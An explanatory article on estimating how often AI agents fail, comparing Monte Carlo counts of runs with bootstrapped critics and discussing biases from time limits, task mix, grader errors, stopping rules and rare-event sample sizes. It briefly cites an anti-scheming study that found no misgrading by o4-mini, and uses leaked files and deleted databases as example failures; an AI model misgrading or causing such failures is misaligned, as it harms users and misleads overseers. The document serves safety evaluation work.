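# Estimating how often AI agents fail: the biases of Monte Carlo rollouts and of learned critics

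## What is being estimated, and how do rollouts and critics estimate it?

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model, carries out a task over many steps. The model picks an action, such as running a command, opening a file or sending an email, receives the result, and picks the next action. Most runs of a good agent end well, but a few end in failures such as a leaked file or a deleted database. Developers want to know how often these failures happen before they release the agent to customers.

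There are two basic ways to find out. The direct one is to execute the agent many times from beginning to end and count the failures. One execution on one task is a run (the literature also has "rollout" and "episode"), and estimating a rate by counting complete runs is the Monte Carlo method. The indirect way is to train a critic, also called a value function: a learned function that takes the state of a half-finished run and predicts the chance that the run will fail. Critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Most critics bootstrap, meaning that the training target for a prediction at one step is the critic's own prediction at the next step. (The statistical resampling method called the bootstrap is unrelated.)

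A count of failures and a critic often give different estimates from the same runs. Sometimes one estimate is wrong, and sometimes the two measure different things, because "how often does the agent fail" has several meanings.

### Which failure rate

The failure probability is the chance that a run reaches a defined failure before it finishes safely. It depends on the current state, so it can differ between an agent that has just read its instructions and one that already holds the production password. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends stating safety requirements as probabilities, such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". A requirement that the agent never does something is less useful, because a language model can act differently each time it is given the same prompt.

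A per-run rate can look very different from a per-step rate. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, March 2026) reports 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, spread over 40 simulated office and technical tasks. By the paper's definitions, 186 of the runs, or 52%, contained a safety violation. The same runs comprised 2,947 steps, so there was one violating run for every 16 steps, or about 6%. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing two agents needs to know which kind of rate they are looking at. The 52% is also an average over very different kinds of task. The rate was 3% for debugging code, 4% for system administration, 80% for handling data and 100% for research and communication. An agent's failure probability therefore depends on the mix of tasks it is given.

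The cumulative failure probability is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $u$, it equals $1-(1-u)^n$. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 runs, which a popular product might complete in a morning.

The expected number of violations in a run is easily confused with the failure probability. Suppose a bursty agent leaks data 50 times in one run out of a hundred and never in the others, while a steady agent leaks once in every second run. Both average 0.5 leaks per run, but the bursty agent fails in 1% of its runs and the steady one in 50%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) encountered this distinction in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Safe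 reinforcement learning usually limits the expected total of some safety cost, whereas the natural requirement for a drone is a limit on the probability of hitting anything during a flight. They point out that, with a suitable choice of cost, the limit on expected cost implies the limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent. The average number of violations can never be smaller than the probability of at least one, so a low average guarantees a low failure probability, while a high average is compatible with either a low or a high one.

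### A run as a Markov chain

To calculate with failure probabilities, researchers usually model a run as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run got there. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which applies this formalism to language models, defines terminal states as states that the chain never leaves. The probability that the chain eventually reaches a given kind of state is called a reachability probability. For an agent, there should be two kinds of terminal state, failure and safe finish, and the failure probability is the probability of reaching failure.

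Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build such a chain from logs. They describe each moment of an agent's run by a short list of yes-or-no facts, treat every combination of answers as a state, and count the moves between states. Their household robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated transition probability is 31/184, or 16.85%. They use these estimates to compute the probability that the run stays safe from the current state onwards, and they interrupt the agent when that probability drops too low.

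Real agents do not obey the Markov assumption exactly. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on their five risk levels, and a chi-squared test rejected it. They predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level alone, and 83.6% of the time from the last three levels. In principle, one can always satisfy the assumption by taking the entire history so far as the state, as Cheikhi and Russo (2023) remark in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. For a language-model agent, that history is the whole transcript, so hardly any two runs ever pass through the same state.

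Write $u(s)$ for the failure probability from state $s$, and $P(s,s')$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. An agent in $s$ moves to some $s'$ and from there fails with probability $u(s')$. Averaging over the possible moves gives the Bellman equation:

$$u(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,u(s'),\qquad u=1\text{ at failure},\quad u=0\text{ at a safe finish}.$$

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies the same function under the name committor, the probability of hitting one end state before another. Roboticists often use the chance of success, $1-u$, instead. For example, *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) assigns the value 1 to reaching the target and 0 to entering the unsafe region.

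Two working states are enough to show most of what goes right and wrong. In state A the agent does ordinary work. In state B it holds a risky permission, say administrator rights on a live database. From A it acquires the permission with probability $p$ and otherwise finishes safely. From B it hands the permission back and returns to A with probability $b$, and otherwise it fails. The Bellman equation becomes two lines,

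$$u(A)=p\,u(B),\qquad u(B)=b\,u(A)+(1-b),$$

and substituting one into the other gives

$$u(A)=\frac{p(1-b)}{1-pb},\qquad u(B)=\frac{1-b}{1-pb}.$$

With $p=b=1/2$, the failure probability is 1/3 from A and 2/3 from B. With $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$, the agent seldom takes the permission and nearly always gives it back, and the failure probability is about 0.0001 from A and 0.0101 from B. Starting from A, that agent fails roughly once in 9,900 runs.

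A run can go from A to B and back any number of times before it ends, and this loop makes the various rates differ. With $p=b=1/2$, a run that starts in A has a 1/2 chance of ever holding the permission, but the average number of times it acquires the permission is 2/3, because some runs acquire it repeatedly. The chance of failing is 1/4 within two steps and 5/16 within four, and it reaches 1/3 only with no limit on the number of steps. The average run takes two steps, so the per-step failure rate is 1/6.

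The equation requires every run to end with probability one, which Fontanari and colleagues state as an assumption. If a run can continue forever, the equation may have many solutions. When $p=b=1$ in the example, the equation reduces to $u(A)=u(B)$, which any shared value satisfies. That agent never stops and never fails, so its true failure probability is zero, but the equation doesn't rule out other values.

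### Three methods on the same three runs

Nobody knows $p$ and $b$ for a real agent. What developers have is a log of runs. Suppose the true values are $p=b=1/2$ and the log contains three runs, all starting in A:

- Run 1: A, B, A, safe finish
- Run 2: A, B, failure
- Run 3: A, safe finish

First-visit Monte Carlo estimates the value of a state by recording whether each run that visited it failed after the first visit, then averaging those records. All three runs visited A and one failed, so the estimate for A is 1/3. Two runs visited B and one of them failed, so the estimate for B is 1/2. Every-visit Monte Carlo instead makes a record for each visit, so it counts run 1 twice under A and gets 1/4. Both versions converge to the true value, but according to *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009), every-visit estimates are in general biased because they average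 over overlapping parts of the same run.

The chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook lists the advantages of the first-visit version. With complete, independent runs, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. Its typical error falls as one over the square root of the number of runs. The estimate for one state does not depend on the estimate for any other, so a developer who cares only about the start of a task can ignore every other state. However, a run contributes nothing to the estimate until it has ended.

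TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, updates after every step. It keeps a current guess for each state, and when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ it shifts the guess for $s$ part of the way towards the guess for $s'$:

$$u(s)\leftarrow u(s)+\alpha\,\bigl(u(s')-u(s)\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1, and the values at failure and safe finish stay fixed at 1 and 0. (Textbooks usually set all terminal values to 0 and give a reward of 1 on entering failure, which leads to the same arithmetic.) The companion chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this update to driving home. A commuter who gets stuck in a traffic jam immediately raises the estimate of the arrival time, based on another estimate, without waiting to get home.

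Both guesses start at 0, and we process the runs in order with $\alpha=1/2$. Run 1 changes nothing because all its targets are 0. In run 2, the move from A to B updates A towards B's guess, which is still 0, and the move from B to failure then raises B's guess to 1/2. In run 3, the move from A to a safe finish leaves A at 0. After this single pass, B's guess is 1/2, but the guess for the starting state, A, is still 0 even though a third of the runs failed, because the failure changed only the guess for the state immediately before it.

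The estimates depend on the order of the runs. If run 2 had come first, B would be at 1/2 when run 1 began, so the move from A to B would raise A to 1/4. The return from B to A would then lower B to 3/8, and the safe finishes of runs 1 and 3 would each halve A, leaving it at 1/16. The estimates also depend on the initial guesses. If both are 1/2, the original order of runs ends with A at 3/16 and B at 3/4.

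Least-squares temporal difference (LSTD) removes the dependence on order, starting guess and step size. With one table entry per state, it first counts transitions. The log contains four departures from A, two of them to B, so the estimate of $p$ is 1/2. It contains two departures from B, one of them back to A, so the estimate of $b$ is also 1/2. LSTD then solves the Bellman equation as though these frequencies were the true probabilities, which gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

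| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First-visit Monte Carlo | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| TD(0), guesses start at 0, runs in order 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| TD(0), guesses start at 0, runs in order 2, 1, 3 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| TD(0), guesses start at 1/2, runs in order 1, 2, 3 | 3/16 | 3/4 |
| LSTD | 1/3 | 2/3 |

LSTD's estimates are exactly right here because the observed frequencies happen to equal the real probabilities. Without run 3, LSTD gives 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, while Monte Carlo gives 1/2 for both.

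LSTD and Monte Carlo agree on A whatever the log contains. In this chain, with every run starting in A, the loops cancel out of the LSTD formula and leave the number of failures divided by the number of runs, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. Grünewälder and Obermayer prove more generally that, with no discounting, the two estimates coincide at any state that every relevant run must pass through first.

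The Monte Carlo and LSTD estimates differ at B because of run 3. Run 3 never visited B, so the Monte Carlo estimate there doesn't use it. The LSTD estimate does, because run 1 went from B back to A, and run 3 is evidence about what happens from A. Combining what happened to several runs after they reached the same state is called pooling. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate it with a shop that tests 100 designs of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. The Monte Carlo estimate for a design is the share of its own visitors who bought something. The TD estimate is the share of its visitors who clicked through, multiplied by the purchase rate at the checkout among visitors from all 100 designs. If purchases are rare, that purchase rate is based on far more data than any single design could supply.

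TD(0) and LSTD are more closely related than they appear in the table. Repeated passes of TD(0) over a fixed log converge to the LSTD solution if the steps are small and each pass applies all its updates together. LSTD finds that solution directly by solving a system of equations. The computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of states, while a single TD(0) update takes very little.

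The TD($\lambda$) family spans the range between TD(0) and Monte Carlo. It passes each prediction error back to earlier states in the run through an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent visits. At $\lambda=1$ it becomes a Monte Carlo method, and which one depends on how the trace handles repeated visits to a state. Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, showed that the conventional trace, which adds up repeated visits, gives a biased method, while a trace that resets at each visit gives an unbiased one.

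Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. Fontanari and colleagues collect pairs of successive states from runs of a simulated robot and label each pair. The label is 0 if the state violates a constraint, 1 if it lies in the target, and otherwise the network's current prediction for the next state. They then train the network to bring its predictions close to the labels, and repeat this because the labels change as the network improves. A second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the labels, which they found makes training more stable. This is TD(0) with a network instead of a table, and it is roughly what "a bootstrapped critic" means in practice.

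### Variance, bias, and answering another question

An estimate depends on the log it came from. Suppose we repeatedly collected a new log of three runs and computed an estimate from each. A method's variance measures how widely these estimates scatter around their average, and its bias is the gap between that average and the truth. Grünewälder and Obermayer average only over logs in which the state appears. With three runs and $p=1/2$, one log in eight contains no visit to B, and an estimate for B from such a log would not be a fair test of the method.

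The usual summary of both kinds of trouble is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2.$$

Mean squared error is convenient but misleading for rare failures. With a single run from A in the log and $p=b=1/2$, the Monte Carlo estimate for A is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Its bias is zero and its variance is 2/9, so its mean squared error is about 0.22. TD(0) with guesses starting at 0 always returns 0 for A after a single run, because only the last step into failure can change a guess, and that step updates B. Its variance is zero and its bias is −1/3, so its mean squared error is 1/9, or about 0.11. The critic therefore has half the mean squared error of the Monte Carlo estimate, even though it has learned nothing about A.

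With $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$ this becomes absurd, because a constant guess of "never fails" has a lower mean squared error than the Monte Carlo count until the log holds more than 9,900 runs. Cheng and Weare therefore judge estimators of rare events on a relative scale, by comparing the variance with the square of the true value. The corresponding relative error, which is the standard error divided by the failure probability, is still 100% for the count at 9,900 runs. Bias has to be checked separately, because relative error measures only scatter and is therefore zero for the constant guess.

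Different biases have different remedies. A finite-sample bias vanishes as the log grows. TD(0)'s estimate of 0 for state A is an example, because the estimates in a table converge to the true values with more runs and suitably shrinking steps. Loops can also give LSTD a finite-sample bias. Engineers sometimes introduce one on purpose. Wang and Wei add a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, so that a move absent from the log does not get probability zero. If an agent has passed through B 100 times without failing, the raw frequency of failure from B is 0, and adding 1 to the count of each of the two possible moves raises the estimate to 1/102. After 100,000 visits, the same adjustment would barely change the estimate.

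A limiting bias remains however long the log becomes. Suppose the critic's input omits whether the agent holds the permission, so the critic must assign one number $v$ to both A and B. With $p=b=1/2$, one step in six leads to failure, one in three to a safe finish, and half of all steps lead back to a working state. The critic's estimate converges to the solution of $v=1/6+v/2$, which is $v=1/3$. That is correct for A but half the true value for B, and more runs would not correct it. The same bias can arise in Cheikhi and Russo's shop example. If one page design attracts people who browse but seldom buy, the purchase rate at the checkout depends on which design a visitor saw, so the Markov assumption fails and the pooled estimate stays wrong for that design.

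An estimate can also be accurate but of the wrong quantity. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a chain with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", where "violated" is the only terminal state. Standard algebra then gives a probability of exactly 1.0 of eventually reaching a violation from every level, and they conclude that every agent will violate safety if left unsupervised indefinitely. Yet only 2 of their 67 code-debugging runs reached a violation. The algebra is correct, but the chain has no safe finish, so the agent keeps taking a risk until a violation occurs. The same thing happens in the two-state example if a safe finish leads straight back to A as the start of a new task. The failure probability becomes 1 from both states, even at $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$. This may be the right answer for an agent that runs permanently, but it is not the chance that a single debugging session ends badly.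 For their monitor, Dhodapkar and Pishori use limited horizons, such as the 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps of the "mild" level.

Fontanari and colleagues diagnose the same problem in robots, and their remedy is to make reaching the target an explicit end state. They contrast this with SQRL, an earlier safety critic that relies partly on a discount, a factor slightly below 1 that multiplies the predicted risk at every step. The discount keeps the estimates away from 1, but they are then no longer failure probabilities. With a factor of 0.9 and $p=b=1/2$, the discounted risk from A is about 0.25, while the failure probability is 0.33. The distortion also depends on when the failure happens. If two agents each fail in a third of their runs, one at the first step and the other at the twentieth, their discounted risks are 0.30 and 0.04.

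## When is a failure rate counted from rollouts unbiased, and how many rollouts does it take?

Suppose a developer runs an agent $n$ times and sees $x$ failures. The Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability $u$ is $x/n$. Each run adds 1 to the count with probability $u$ and 0 otherwise, so the count averages $nu$ and the estimate averages $u$, which means it is unbiased. This argument requires no Markov assumption and doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it applies to a language model with a hundred-page transcript as well as to a two-state Markov chain.

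For a failure rate counted from rollouts to be unbiased, every run must continue until it ends, the tasks must come from the same mix as in real use, each run must be labeled correctly, and the developer must fix the number of runs, $n$, before starting. The runs don't need to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the runs are related. But related runs lead the developer to misjudge how far the estimate might be from the true rate.

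### Time limits, task mix and labels

Agents are slow, so evaluators often cut off long runs. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, stops an agent after 1,800 seconds. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 99% of its preliminary runs in roughly half that time. Counting unfinished runs as safe biases the estimated failure rate down, because some of them would have failed later. For example, the earlier two-state agent acquires a risky permission with probability 1/2 and then returns it with probability 1/2. It fails in 1/3 of its runs, but in only 1/4 of them within two steps. With a two-step limit, the estimate therefore averages 1/4 if unfinished runs count as safe and 1/2 if they count as failures.

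The true failure probability always lies between those two averages, so a developer can report both. They can be far apart when failures are rare. If 1 run in 10,000 fails and 1 in 200 reaches the time limit, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.0051.

Discarding the unfinished runs can also bias the estimate. It gives the failure rate among runs that finish in time, which is too low if failures tend to come late and too high if safe finishes do. In the two-state example, it happens to give exactly 1/3 with a limit of two steps, but 2/7 with a limit of three. A developer can also redefine the failure as "failure within 30 minutes". The count is then unbiased, but it estimates a different quantity. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, emphasise that changing the resource limit or the scoring program changes what an evaluation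 measures.

The mix of tasks matters in the same way. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three quarters of requests are for the harder task, the agent fails on 65% of requests. A test that runs both tasks equally often gives a failure rate of 50%, and more runs in the same proportion make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 65%. A developer who knows how often users request each kind of task can correct this by estimating a failure rate for each kind and weighting it by that kind's share of requests. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the test includes every kind of task that users request.

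Errors in the labels have very unequal effects. If the grader misses a fraction $m$ of the failures and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the safe runs, the measured rate averages

$$u(1-m)+(1-u)f.$$

If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the estimate falls by a fifth, which is tolerable for many purposes. False alarms distort the estimate far more, because almost all the runs are safe. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs and the grader wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000, the measured rate averages about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate. The developer can remove these false alarms by reading the roughly eleven flagged runs in every 10,000, but finding the missed failures would mean reading all the others.

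### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Most evaluations run each task several times. The runs of one task are then related, because they share whatever makes that task easy or hard. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the overall average into two parts. With $M$ tasks drawn at random from the population of interest, $N$ runs of each, and a failure probability $u_i$ for task $i$,

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_i)}{M}+\frac{\text{average of }u_i(1-u_i)}{NM}.$$

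The first term comes from having tested only $M$ tasks, and more runs per task don't reduce it. The second term is noise from individual runs and shrinks with every additional run.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu drew each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The overall success rate was 0.4825. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, smaller by a factor of 2.9. Both calculations give the same average, so the mistake can't be detected from the success rate alone. By the formula above, 400 different tasks with one run each would have had a standard error of 0.025. When tasks take little effort to write, running more of them is therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs than repeating a few, at least for estimating the overall rate.

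A company that only wants to know how often its agent fails on one fixed benchmark can ignore the first term and rerun the same tasks until the noise is negligible.

### Stopping when a failure appears

It is tempting to keep running an agent until it fails and then report one failure in $N$ runs. The report is biased up, by a lot. With a true rate of $u$, the average of $1/N$ is

$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,u(1-u)^{N-1}=\frac{u}{1-u}\ln\frac{1}{u}.$$

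For $u=0.001$ this is about 0.0069, almost seven times the true rate. The first failure takes 1,000 runs on average, but about a tenth of the time it comes within the first 105, and the reported rate is then at least 0.0095. These early failures account for most of the average of $1/N$.

The remedy is to keep running until $r$ failures have occurred, with $r$ at least 2, and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the total number of runs. The stopping rule guarantees that the last run is a failure, so the formula excludes it from both counts. The chance of stopping at run $N$ is $\binom{N-1}{r-1}u^r(1-u)^{N-r}$, where $u$ is the true failure rate. Multiplying by $(r-1)/(N-1)$ turns the binomial coefficient into $\binom{N-2}{r-2}$, so the product is $u$ times the chance of stopping at run $N-1$ when waiting for $r-1$ failures. Those chances sum to 1 over all possible $N$, so the expected value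 of the estimate is $u$, and the estimate is unbiased.

Running the agent until it has failed a fixed number of times is useful when nobody knows the order of magnitude of its failure rate $u$. Stopping after 100 failures gives a relative error of about 10% whether the agent fails once in 50 runs or once in 50,000. However, the number of runs needed is hard to predict, because its expected value, $100/u$, depends on the unknown rate.

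With $r=1$, the only unbiased estimate is 1 if the first run fails and 0 otherwise. This is absurd, because in the second case the estimate is 0 no matter how many more runs it took to see a failure.

The same problem arises more often, and less obviously, when a team retests after each change. The team runs 1,000 tests, finds a failure, changes the prompt, and runs another 1,000, repeating this until a batch has no failures. Suppose the changes do nothing and the true failure rate stays at 0.001. Each batch has a 37% chance of containing no failures, so the team gets a clean batch after fewer than three attempts on average and reports a rate of zero. If the changes do nothing, pooling all the batches greatly reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the team still stopped on a good result. To get an unbiased estimate, the team can run a new batch of fixed size after the last change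 and report the result whatever it is.

Giving extra runs to tasks that look risky can also distort a count. Singh and Singh point out that when the number of runs depends on earlier outcomes, analysts can't use the formulas for a fixed number of runs and have to model how the runs were allocated.

### Counting from an intermediate state

Monte Carlo can also estimate the failure probability from a state in the middle of a task, such as state B, where the agent holds the risky permission. The first-visit estimate is the fraction of runs reaching B that later failed. It is unbiased, conditional on at least one run visiting the state, a result that Grünewälder and Obermayer credit to Singh and Sutton. This holds even though the number of runs that reach B is random, which seems to breach the fourth condition. Whether a run reaches B is settled before anything happens after B, so each run that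 gets there fails with probability $u(B)$, however many do.

Every-visit Monte Carlo adds a record each time a run returns to B, and these records overlap. The overlap can bias estimates of a quantity that builds up during a run. With both probabilities at 1/2, the two-state agent acquires the permission an average of 2/3 times per run. Suppose a developer estimates this average by recording, at each visit to A, how many acquisitions are still to come. A run that loops many times has a large total at its first visit, but it also adds many later records with smaller totals. With a single run, the every-visit estimate is 1/2 on average instead of 2/3. With $n$ runs the shortfall is $1/(3(n+1))$, so this finite-sample bias approaches zero as $n$ grows.

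For a failure probability, the same overlap causes no bias if the Markov assumption holds. All visits within a run are recorded with the same outcome, since the run either fails or doesn't. The chance of returning is the same at each visit, whatever happened before, so the number of visits is independent of how the run ends. Runs with many visits get more weight in the average, but they are just as likely to fail as the others.

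The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, and the additional records add no new information because they copy outcomes already in the log. If $q$ is the probability of returning to the state, the every-visit estimate from a large log has $1+q$ times the variance of the first-visit estimate. For state A in the example, $q$ is 1/4, so every-visit counting has 25% more variance. For an agent that loops constantly, the increase approaches 100%.

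Real agents break the Markov assumption, and then every-visit counting can be wrong even for failure probabilities. Suppose half the runs try a locked file once, give up, and finish safely. The other half try it five times, and 20% of those runs end by doing something destructive. The failure probability after first trying the file is 10%, and first-visit counting converges to that. Every-visit counting converges to 16.7%, however many rollouts are run, because the persistent runs supply five sixths of the records. The first-visit estimate is still an average over all the ways a run can first arrive at the file, so the risk is higher for a run that has already tried the file four times without success.

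### At least one failure in many runs

Before a release, the probability of at least one failure over many runs often matters more than the failure rate per run, $u$. For $k$ independent runs, this probability is $1-(1-u)^k$, and the obvious estimate replaces $u$ with $x/n$. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, even though $x/n$ is unbiased. The curve $1-(1-u)^k$ flattens as $u$ rises, so overestimating $u$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

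The bias can be large. Suppose the true rate is 0.001 and the developer uses 1,000 runs to estimate the risk over the next 1,000. The true cumulative risk is 0.63, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.47.

An unbiased alternative uses the logged runs themselves as examples of what could happen. Pick $k$ of the $n$ runs without replacement, note whether any of them failed, and average over all possible choices. With $x$ failures in the log, this gives

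$$1-\binom{n-x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Any $k$ distinct runs are a fair sample of $k$ runs, so the average over all such choices is unbiased. With one failure in ten runs and $k=5$, the formula gives 0.50, because half of all choices include the failed run. The plug-in estimate is 0.41. Milletarì and Kundu attribute the difference to the plug-in method, in effect, drawing runs with replacement. It can pick the same safe run several times, whereas a new run could have failed.

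A popular reliability score for agents, pass^k, uses the same calculation to measure success instead of failure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. If every unsuccessful attempt counts as a failure, the cumulative failure probability is one minus pass^k. The paper estimates pass^k as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts.

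*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) instead uses the plug-in version, defining pass^k as $(c/n)^k$, which is correct if $c/n$ is the true success rate but too optimistic if it comes from a few trials. CHI-Bench runs each task three times and uses the combinatorial formula with $k=3$. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time, the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.73. The combinatorial estimate from three runs averages exactly that, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.80 and so understates the risk of at least one failure, giving 0.20 on average instead of 0.27.

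The combinatorial formula also needs real runs as its input. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) examines an evaluation that computed pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, by treating the unit tests of one program as separate attempts to write it. One agent's program passed 4 of 10 tests and another's passed 2 of 5, so both passed 40%, but the misapplied formula scored them 0.976 and 1.000 at $k=5$. The second program scored higher only because it had fewer tests. Treating the steps of a single agent run as separate runs would be the same mistake.

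The formula requires $k$ to be at most $n$, and no cleverer one can avoid this. Whatever number $g(x)$ a method reports after seeing $x$ failures, its average is

$$\sum_{x=0}^{n} g(x)\binom{n}{x}u^x(1-u)^{n-x},$$

which is a polynomial in $u$ of degree at most $n$. The cumulative risk $1-(1-u)^k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$. Two polynomials that agree for every $u$ between 0 and 1 must be identical, so for $k$ greater than $n$ the average cannot equal the risk at every possible rate. A developer with 1,000 runs therefore has no unbiased estimate of the risk over 10,000.

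At the boundary, $k=n$, the unbiased estimate exists but is crude. It equals 1 if the log contains any failure and 0 otherwise. In the example with 1,000 runs and a rate of 0.001, it is 1 in 63% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average is correct but no single estimate is close to the true value of about 0.63. The plug-in estimate is biased but has the lower mean squared error here, about 0.17 against 0.23. Neither is a good basis for a release decision. An upper limit on $u$, converted into an upper limit on the cumulative risk, better reflects what 1,000 runs can support.

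All this assumes that every run has the same failure probability. If users bring a new task each time, the assumption does no harm, because the risk over $k$ runs depends only on the average failure rate. If one user repeats the same task $k$ times, the risk also depends on how much the rate varies between tasks. Suppose 10% of single runs fail. Every task might fail 10% of the time, or a tenth of the tasks might always fail and the rest never. The chance of at least one failure in two runs of the same task is 19% in the first case and 10% in the second. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish these cases, however many tasks it includes. On the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2% of them, but it did so on about 25%.

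Singh and Singh prove more generally that with $n$ runs per task, even an unlimited supply of tasks generally leaves the risk over more than $n$ repetitions undetermined. They measured this ambiguity on public data in which Llama 3 models had attempted each of over a hundred problems 10,000 times. They tested how precisely one could estimate the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail from 16 attempts per problem. (The mathematics is the same with success and failure exchanged.) Across four combinations of model and problem set, the largest estimate compatible with the data was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the smallest. For one set of school mathematics problems, 64 attempts per problem almost eliminated the gap, so the ambiguity depends heavily on how difficulty varies between tasks. A forecaster can always get a single number by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty, but the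 number depends on that assumption.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

The outcome of one run has variance $u(1-u)$, so the average of $n$ independent runs has variance $u(1-u)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $u$ gives the relative error:

$$\text{relative error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-u}{nu}}.$$

For rare failures, the relative error is close to one over the square root of $nu$, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however many runs that takes.

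| True failure rate | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing any failure | Chance that 2,000 runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 300 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million | 99.8% |

A million agent runs of five minutes each take nine and a half years of machine time. Developers can spread the runs over many machines, but they still have to pay for all that time. One full pass of *CHI-Bench* takes 6,750 runs, divided among 30 combinations of model and supporting software, so each combination gets only 225. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers failures with a probability of one in a billion, which could still occur regularly if a billion people used agents. With plain counting, a developer would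 need a billion runs to expect one such failure.

Comparing two agents' failure rates takes even more runs. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that safety training has cut a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 470,000 runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this problem in a small model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret tokens safely. The model failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Samples of 2,000 from before and after fine-tuning typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand samples in total.

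A count of zero failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $u$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of $u\approx 3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. For 2,000 clean runs the limit is 0.0015, or 1 in 667. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an anti-scheming study that found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which gives a limit of about 1 in 930.

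The limit is less reassuring as a cumulative risk. It is the failure rate at which $n$ runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean, so at that rate the next $n$ runs have a 95% chance of including a failure, and even the next $n/10$ runs have a 26% chance. A clean test therefore supports strong claims only about deployments much smaller than the test.

The usual error bar is useless when there are no failures, because it replaces $u$ by $x/n$ in the variance formula and so gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't establish a true rate of zero. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead use Wilson intervals for their direct counts. These have a positive width even with zero failures, and for 2,000 clean runs the 95% interval extends to about 0.0019. This is slightly wider than the rule of three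 gives, because the Wilson interval allows 2.5% for error on each side instead of 5% on one.

The rule of three also assumes independent runs, and its upper limit can be far too low when they aren't. Suppose 1% of tasks always trigger a failure and the rest never do. A developer who runs 20 tasks 100 times each has 2,000 runs, but there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 tasks triggers a failure. The rule then gives an upper limit of 0.15%, although the true rate is 1%. With one run on each of 2,000 different tasks, the developer would almost certainly have seen about 20 failures.

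These examples show that an unbiased estimate can be nearly worthless. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate estimated from 2,000 runs is zero 82% of the time and at least five times too high otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because it would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, but a developer usually runs the test only once.

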